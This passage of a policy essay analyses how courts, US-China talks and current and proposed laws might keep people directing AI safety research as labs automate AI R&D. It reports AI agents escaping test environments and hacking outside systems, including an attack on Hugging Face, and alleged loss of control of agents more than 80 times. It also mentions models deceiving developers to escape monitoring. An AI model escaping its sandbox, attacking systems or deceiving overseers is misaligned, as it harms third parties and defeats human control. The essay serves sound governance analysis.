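Both courts also left some room for a lab to argue for a slowdown. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit disagreed about what had happened and upheld the exclusion, but it did so because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because Anthropic supported regulation. A lab that publicly asks for slower development is in a better legal position than one that turns down a customer's terms. This may not reassure employees, however. In a brief to Lin, 38 people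 from major AI companies warned that the measures could discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

### The case for speed

The national-security argument is strongest if automated AI research gives an advantage that grows. Suppose American and Chinese labs are level, and the Chinese labs double their pace by automating research. After a year, they lead by a year of work at the American labs' pace. If their better models then speed up research again, the gap widens faster, and the American labs may never catch up by adopting the same methods later.

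Such a lead could quickly become military power. If a Chinese lab had built Mythos first, American defenders would not have had their two-month head start, and the Chinese government could have used that time to break into American systems. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, according to The Times of Israel. He meant this as a reason for caution, but a general could reasonably take it as a reason to get such a swarm first. The lead could also bring economic power, because a country with far more AI labor could design chips, medicines and weapons faster and use the income to buy more computing power.

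On this view, slowing down doesn't improve safety, because if an authoritarian government takes the lead, it decides how carefully to develop the most dangerous systems, and the country that waited has no say. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He warns in his September essay that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

One reply is that an AI system gives its owner power only if the owner controls it. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%, but lowers its chance of controlling the system from 90% to 50%. Its chance of being first with a system it controls falls from 45% to 40%. If racing lowered the chance of control only to 70%, the figure would rise to 56%, and racing would look better. So the argument depends heavily on how much control a country loses by hurrying. Nobody can measure that well, and OpenAI's loss of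 control over its own agents in July is a reason not to assume it is small. *The Manhattan Trap* goes further and concludes that a state should hold back even if its rival is fairly unlikely to do the same.

The argument for speed also assumes that the rival is racing or soon will be. If each government hurries because it expects the other to, both can end up in a race that neither wanted. But a government that waits for certainty may learn too late that its rival is racing, so uncertainty about China's intentions is a better reason to collect evidence and negotiate than to ignore the danger.

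### Trump's reply and the talks with China

On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, Trump responded to the labs' calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" that were raising "things that won't happen". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, adds that his allies dismissed the labs' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

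Trump announced no penalty for the labs that had asked to slow down, and 16 days later he signed the White House Accord with them. In August, his administration had set up a voluntary pre-release security review for advanced models. The administration wants American labs to lead, but it has accepted at least some checks that take time.

Xi Jinping visited the White House later in September. The US then announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) describe what each side said about it.

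| Occasion | What was agreed, and who says so | On record or only said |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel, according to the US | US announcement |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails" are needed, according to Trump | Said, without details |
| Shenzhen, November | AI should stay "always under human control", according to China | China's account of the talks |
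| Shenzhen, November | People must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Said, and absent from the written statements |

An incident channel could help if agents escaped from a lab and attacked systems in the other country, but neither government has said that the channel covers automated research. The Chinese phrase comes closest to calling for human direction, but a government could call AI "under human control" if people can switch it off, even when AI chooses every research question and judges every answer. Bessent's version is more specific and concerns weapons. The Trump administration had spent months fighting a company that wanted limits on their autonomy.

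### How fast Chinese labs are automating

Chinese labs have published less about their own automation than Anthropic and OpenAI have. The Shanghai company MiniMax said in March 2026 that its M2.7 model could handle 30% to 50% of its reinforcement learning research workflow. Like the American figures, this comes from the company selling the model, and it doesn't show who chose the research questions. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described self-improving AI as the last stage on a path to superintelligence, but he was stating an ambition, which doesn't show how much progress Alibaba has made.

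The gap between Chinese and American models gives some indirect evidence. Suppose Chinese labs were three months behind in October 2025, when Anthropic's progress sped up, and then kept their old pace. If the American frontier moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as before (the range of METR's main estimates), Chinese labs would have been six to eight months behind by November 2026. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out.

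Chinese labs have therefore probably sped up too. They may have automated research, bought more processors or trained their models on American models' answers, but the gap doesn't show which. The cause matters for policy. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs that mostly copy them would slow down too, while those that have automated their own research could keep going and take the lead.

### Whether the pressure reaches safety research

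So far the government has pressed labs mainly over what their models are allowed to do and whether America stays ahead. Officials can see a contract clause, a late release or an essay calling for a slowdown, but they are much less likely to notice a slow safety team unless it delays a model. A lab that keeps people in charge of safety research while automating its capabilities research can truthfully tell the government that it is building models as fast as it can.

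The government can put indirect pressure on safety research by shortening the time available for it. If a lab built models faster to please the government, its human-directed safety team would fall further behind, and the lab would have a stronger reason to automate that team's work.

In its ruling, the D.C. Circuit also counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which are a result of safety research, as part of the risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A lab that wants military contracts now has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models, which could change what safety researchers work on even if people still direct the research.

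The same worry gives the Pentagon a reason to want good safety research. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An army has more use for a predictable model, and for evidence that it will stay that way. That evidence is of little use if it comes from another model the army can't inspect, so a military buyer has its own reason to ask who judged the results.

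## Laws that would keep people in charge

A law can bind all of a lab's rivals, including those that wouldn't sign a promise or an industry agreement, so a lab that keeps people in charge no longer risks being the only one. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than one point was enough to hold a lab to its promise if its rival was bound too. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the penalty has to be more than four points. A law therefore needs either inspectors who rarely miss a violation or fines much larger than what a lab can gain by breaking the law.

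To keep people in charge of safety research, a law would have to cover the research a lab does internally as well as the models it sells, and require people to make decisions rather than require the lab to file reports. It would also have to bind every serious competitor and take effect before AI has taken over most of the research. No law in force in December 2026 does all of this.

### The laws already passed

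The European Union's AI Act has the largest penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, at its third-quarter pace, would be about $2 billion. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

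It is much less clear whether the EU AI Act covers research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. Recital 97, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, supports both readings. It says that models with systemic risk, roughly the most powerful ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market.

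This became a practical question after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the exemption means the Act doesn't cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a company sets out to do, and nobody planned the escapes. The Commission could also cite Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of December 4, says the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December.

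Even if the Commission wins, a lab would only have to show that it had assessed and reduced the risks from its research agents. The agents could still choose every research question. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but AI research isn't on its list of high-risk uses.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers AI models that companies use internally. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of such risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes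 the approach as letting companies design and disclose their own practices while government bodies check their claims. It adds that California still has to respond to recursive self-improvement.

SB 53 doesn't require humans to make decisions about safety research, but it gives limited legal force to a lab's promise that they will. A developer could probably comply with the law by publishing a framework that says AI judges all its safety research. But developers must follow the frameworks they publish. If a lab wrote that a named employee judges every safety result behind a new model and then broke that rule, California could fine it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter. A lab can also drop the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change.

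New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that rule and made the act similar to SB 53, except that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The public would learn more about how a lab oversees its research under these laws, but none of them sets a minimum level of oversight.

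### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that Congress had by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. By contrast, the first of the three, the FRONTIER Act, developed from a draft that proposed preempting state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in June (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

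Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. That approval would come late for safety research, because a lab could fully automate the research, use the new model internally for months, and then submit the AI's findings with its application.

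The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes much further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups had also asked for more examination of models before internal use, in a September letter to Senate leaders. The draft would let the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast a company's models improve. It could also make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read the draft as letting CAISI, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

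This is the only one of the three bills that could turn human direction into a legal duty, but only if CAISI chose to use its power. An administration that wanted faster AI could leave that power unused, or accept a weekly summary as meaningful oversight. Congress could prevent this by writing a minimum requirement into the bill, such as having a named person judge each safety result that a lab relies on to train or release a model.

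Most of the draft would also take effect slowly. Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the president signed the act in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The actual signing would be later, because bills that haven't passed when the present Congress ends in early January have to start again in the next one.

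Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar prefer a ban. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). In mid-September, Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on the bill (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

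The narrower ban would help a lab that wants people to direct its safety research, because rivals could no longer let AI run their whole development process. New models would probably arrive more slowly, so a human-directed safety team could more easily keep up. But a lab could obey the ban by keeping a few people working on new models while AI chose and judged all its safety research.

Anthropic's proposal, set out in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require outside testing of frontier models, much as for aircraft, for four dangers that include automated AI research. The government could then block a model's release. His proposal doesn't require people to direct any research. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a leaked draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October is weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might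 even make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now.

### California's new bills

California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on December 7, 2026, the first day of their new session. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the two co-sponsored by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. One of them, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53 by placing evaluators inside labs, toughening enforcement and treating recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. It would also lower the threshold for covered models to 10^25 operations. Labs would have to account for how far they had automated their research to evaluators who could see the work.

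SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would directly regulate the pace of AI research. It would limit the share of computing power that a lab spends on AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make a lab wait before using a new model for AI research. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that labs would publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing power. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs, and the state's emergency office would adjust the caps every quarter.

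The caps would need to be adjusted as labs gain computing power. Suppose a lab spends 60% of its computing power on making models more capable, and the law cuts this to 30%. By Greenblatt's formula for software progress, the lab slows by about 27%. If its total computing power then doubles, 30% of the new total equals 60% of the old one, and the lab returns to its former speed.

Despite the bill's name, none of these measures puts a person in charge of a research decision. The waiting period comes closest, because it would give people time to study a new model before it helped build its successor. The previous model would continue the research in the meantime, so the wait might slow a lab only a little. But the lab could also have AI check the new model instead of people.

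A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. This appears to be the temporary moratorium on self-improving AI described in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). It is part of a package that would also strengthen human oversight.

California might act sooner than Congress. Both the governor and the governor-elect support new rules, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). A bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, though a two-thirds vote can make it effective immediately. But the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out, and Congress could override a state law.

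### A compact between governments

No American law can bind a Chinese lab that does its research and sells its models at home. Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with the other members, which include the United States, China and the European Union. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

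A G20 agreement could include the governments of nearly every serious competitor, but G20 declarations aren't legally binding. Each government would have to turn the agreement into national law, and "human oversight" might mean anything from having an off switch to having a person judge each result. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain may not have its own law ready when others sign.

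| Law or proposal | Does it reach research inside the lab? | Does it require human decisions? | Whom does it bind? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Not in research | Companies selling in the EU | In force |
| SB 53 | Yes | No, reports only | Large developers within California's reach | In force |
| RAISE Act | Yes | No, reports only | Large developers active in New York | January 2027 |
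| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Partly | No | US developers | Not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Mainly at release | No | Companies releasing models in the US | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | If CAISI chooses | US developers | Mostly 18 months after passing |
| Ban on self-improvement | Yes | Some, in building new models | US developers | Not yet a bill |
| SB 27 | Yes | No, it limits computing power and pace | Five fastest-moving labs | January 2028 if passed in 2027 |
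| Manchester Compact | Undecided | As a principle | Countries that sign | 2027 at the earliest |

### Human approval for every new model

A proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is more specific about which decisions people would keep. In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) assume that a moratorium is unachievable, because every leading developer in every major jurisdiction would have to accept it and submit to verification. They would let AI do most AI research under a fixed division of authority.

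| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which actions in a project count as routine | Human researchers, before the project starts |
| Routine research steps | The AI, without waiting |
| Changes to the next model's training or tests | People, after reading a written case |
| Creating a successor model or promoting it | People, every time |
| Restarting research after a safety stop | A person on an outside review panel |

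The outside panel would answer to a government body and could go to it without going through the company's board. Nobody inside the company could restart research after a stop, so managers who were behind schedule couldn't overrule it. METR has no such power over Anthropic.

The panel would need people on call to clear false alarms quickly. If a false alarm stopped a research run once a week and the panel took a day to clear it, the run would be idle a seventh of the time. A lab could tolerate that if its rivals were subject to the same rule, but if the panel took a week, the run would always be idle.

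Ginns and colleagues tested the structure against five hypothetical incidents, based on things AI systems have done in experiments, and found that it would have stopped three before they took effect. This is a useful check on the design, but no lab has used the structure with real staff and deadlines.

The proposal falls short of human direction as defined at the beginning, because AI could choose the questions in routine safety research and judge the answers. People would then approve a new model largely on that evidence. The law could fix this with a small change, by putting every safety result that supports a new model in the class that needs human judgment. The person approving the model would then have evidence that other people had examined.

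### Liability and California's suit against OpenAI

A state can penalize a lab for harm without a law about AI research. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, under a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

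In its suit, California also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public and obstructing the investigation. The state alleges that company officials told the attorney general's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond blog posts, other public material and some redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

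SB 53 was a poor fit for such an incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if someone is actually harmed. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

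California's unfair practices law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if it counted eighty incidents and $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. A court can also order a company to change its practices. Without any new law, it could, for example, require OpenAI to have a person approve any test in which agents might reach outside systems.

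Ordinary negligence law gives labs a more general reason to be careful. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would prevent. A $5 million human review that lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point prevents $10 million of expected damage, so a lab that skips it is negligent under this test. If the review lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, it prevents $1 million, and the lab can reasonably skip it.

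Liability gives labs a reason to keep people in charge only while people are good at preventing harm. If automated reviewers caught more errors for less money, a lab could defend itself by showing that it had used them, and a court might one day find it careless to rely on people. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give labs an even stronger reason to choose whatever prevents accidents most cheaply, whether a person or a machine.

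Lawsuits also tend to come after the harm and take years. They are most useful against accidents like the Hugging Face attack, which are serious enough to sue over and small enough for a company to pay for. Every lab may still learn from California's suit that regulators will ask who was watching the agents, and a lab that can name a person and produce that person's notes will have a better answer.

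### When approval becomes a formality

A law requiring a person to sign off doesn't ensure that the person thinks about what they are signing. A reviewer with two working days to read 2,000 pages of evidence on a new model would have about 29 seconds a page. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) warns that requirements for "human oversight" may write vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight and control into law. The SAFE draft's phrase "meaningful human oversight" would carry this risk until CAISI defined it.

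Lawmakers can define human review by what the reviewer has to do. American financial law offers a model. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies have had to certify their accounts personally, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. An AI law could require reviewers to state which evidence they examined besides the AI's own summary, and inspectors could test reviewers with planted errors. The penalty should apply only to false statements, because a reviewer who faced prison for an honest mistake would probably refuse the job, and labs already have too few qualified reviewers.

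### Research that moves abroad

A company could respond to strict rules by moving its research to a country without them. Laws about research are easier to escape this way than laws about products. A lab that moves its agents from California to another country may leave an inspector's jurisdiction, but it still has to follow European rules on what it sells in Europe.

A government can make access to its market depend on how a company developed its product. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects foreign factories and can keep their drugs out of the country if the company refuses an inspection. An AI regulator could likewise keep a model off the market unless its developer let inspectors question the people who judged the safety research, wherever they worked.

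Moving would also be difficult for the largest labs, which depend on data centers, experienced staff and American customers. The objection is stronger for foreign rivals, since a lab that sells mainly in China has little to lose from an American import ban. American rules could still keep people in charge for the few months that the lead over Chinese developers allows, but keeping them in charge for longer would take an agreement with China.

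### Definitions that catch ordinary work

AI already helps build AI, so a law that defines self-improvement carelessly could ban much ordinary software engineering. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's statement that early versions of its GPT-5.3-Codex model helped staff improve the training of later versions. A ban on using AI to help train its successors would have made that illegal, even with engineers directing the work.

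Lawmakers also have no obvious point at which to limit AI self-improvement. In *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects it to emerge through many compounding steps rather than one breakthrough. The institute also points out in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that there is no agreed way to measure it.

A law could define self-improvement by whether people still control the process. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) sets three conditions: the system makes lasting changes to whatever produces its intelligence, each round makes it better at changing itself, and people have only limited control over the process. A company would have to ask whether the system can alter its code or training from one release to the next without a person reviewing each important change. The definition would not cover an engineer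 who uses AI to write training software and reviews the result.

Ginns and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which AI changes itself or its successor "without human involvement". A lab could easily evade a legal test based on that definition by having somebody click a button once a month. The Stanford version is harder to evade but would sometimes cover ordinary work that nobody had reviewed. A lab could clear itself by showing who reviewed each important change, which would give it a reason to keep that person on the job.
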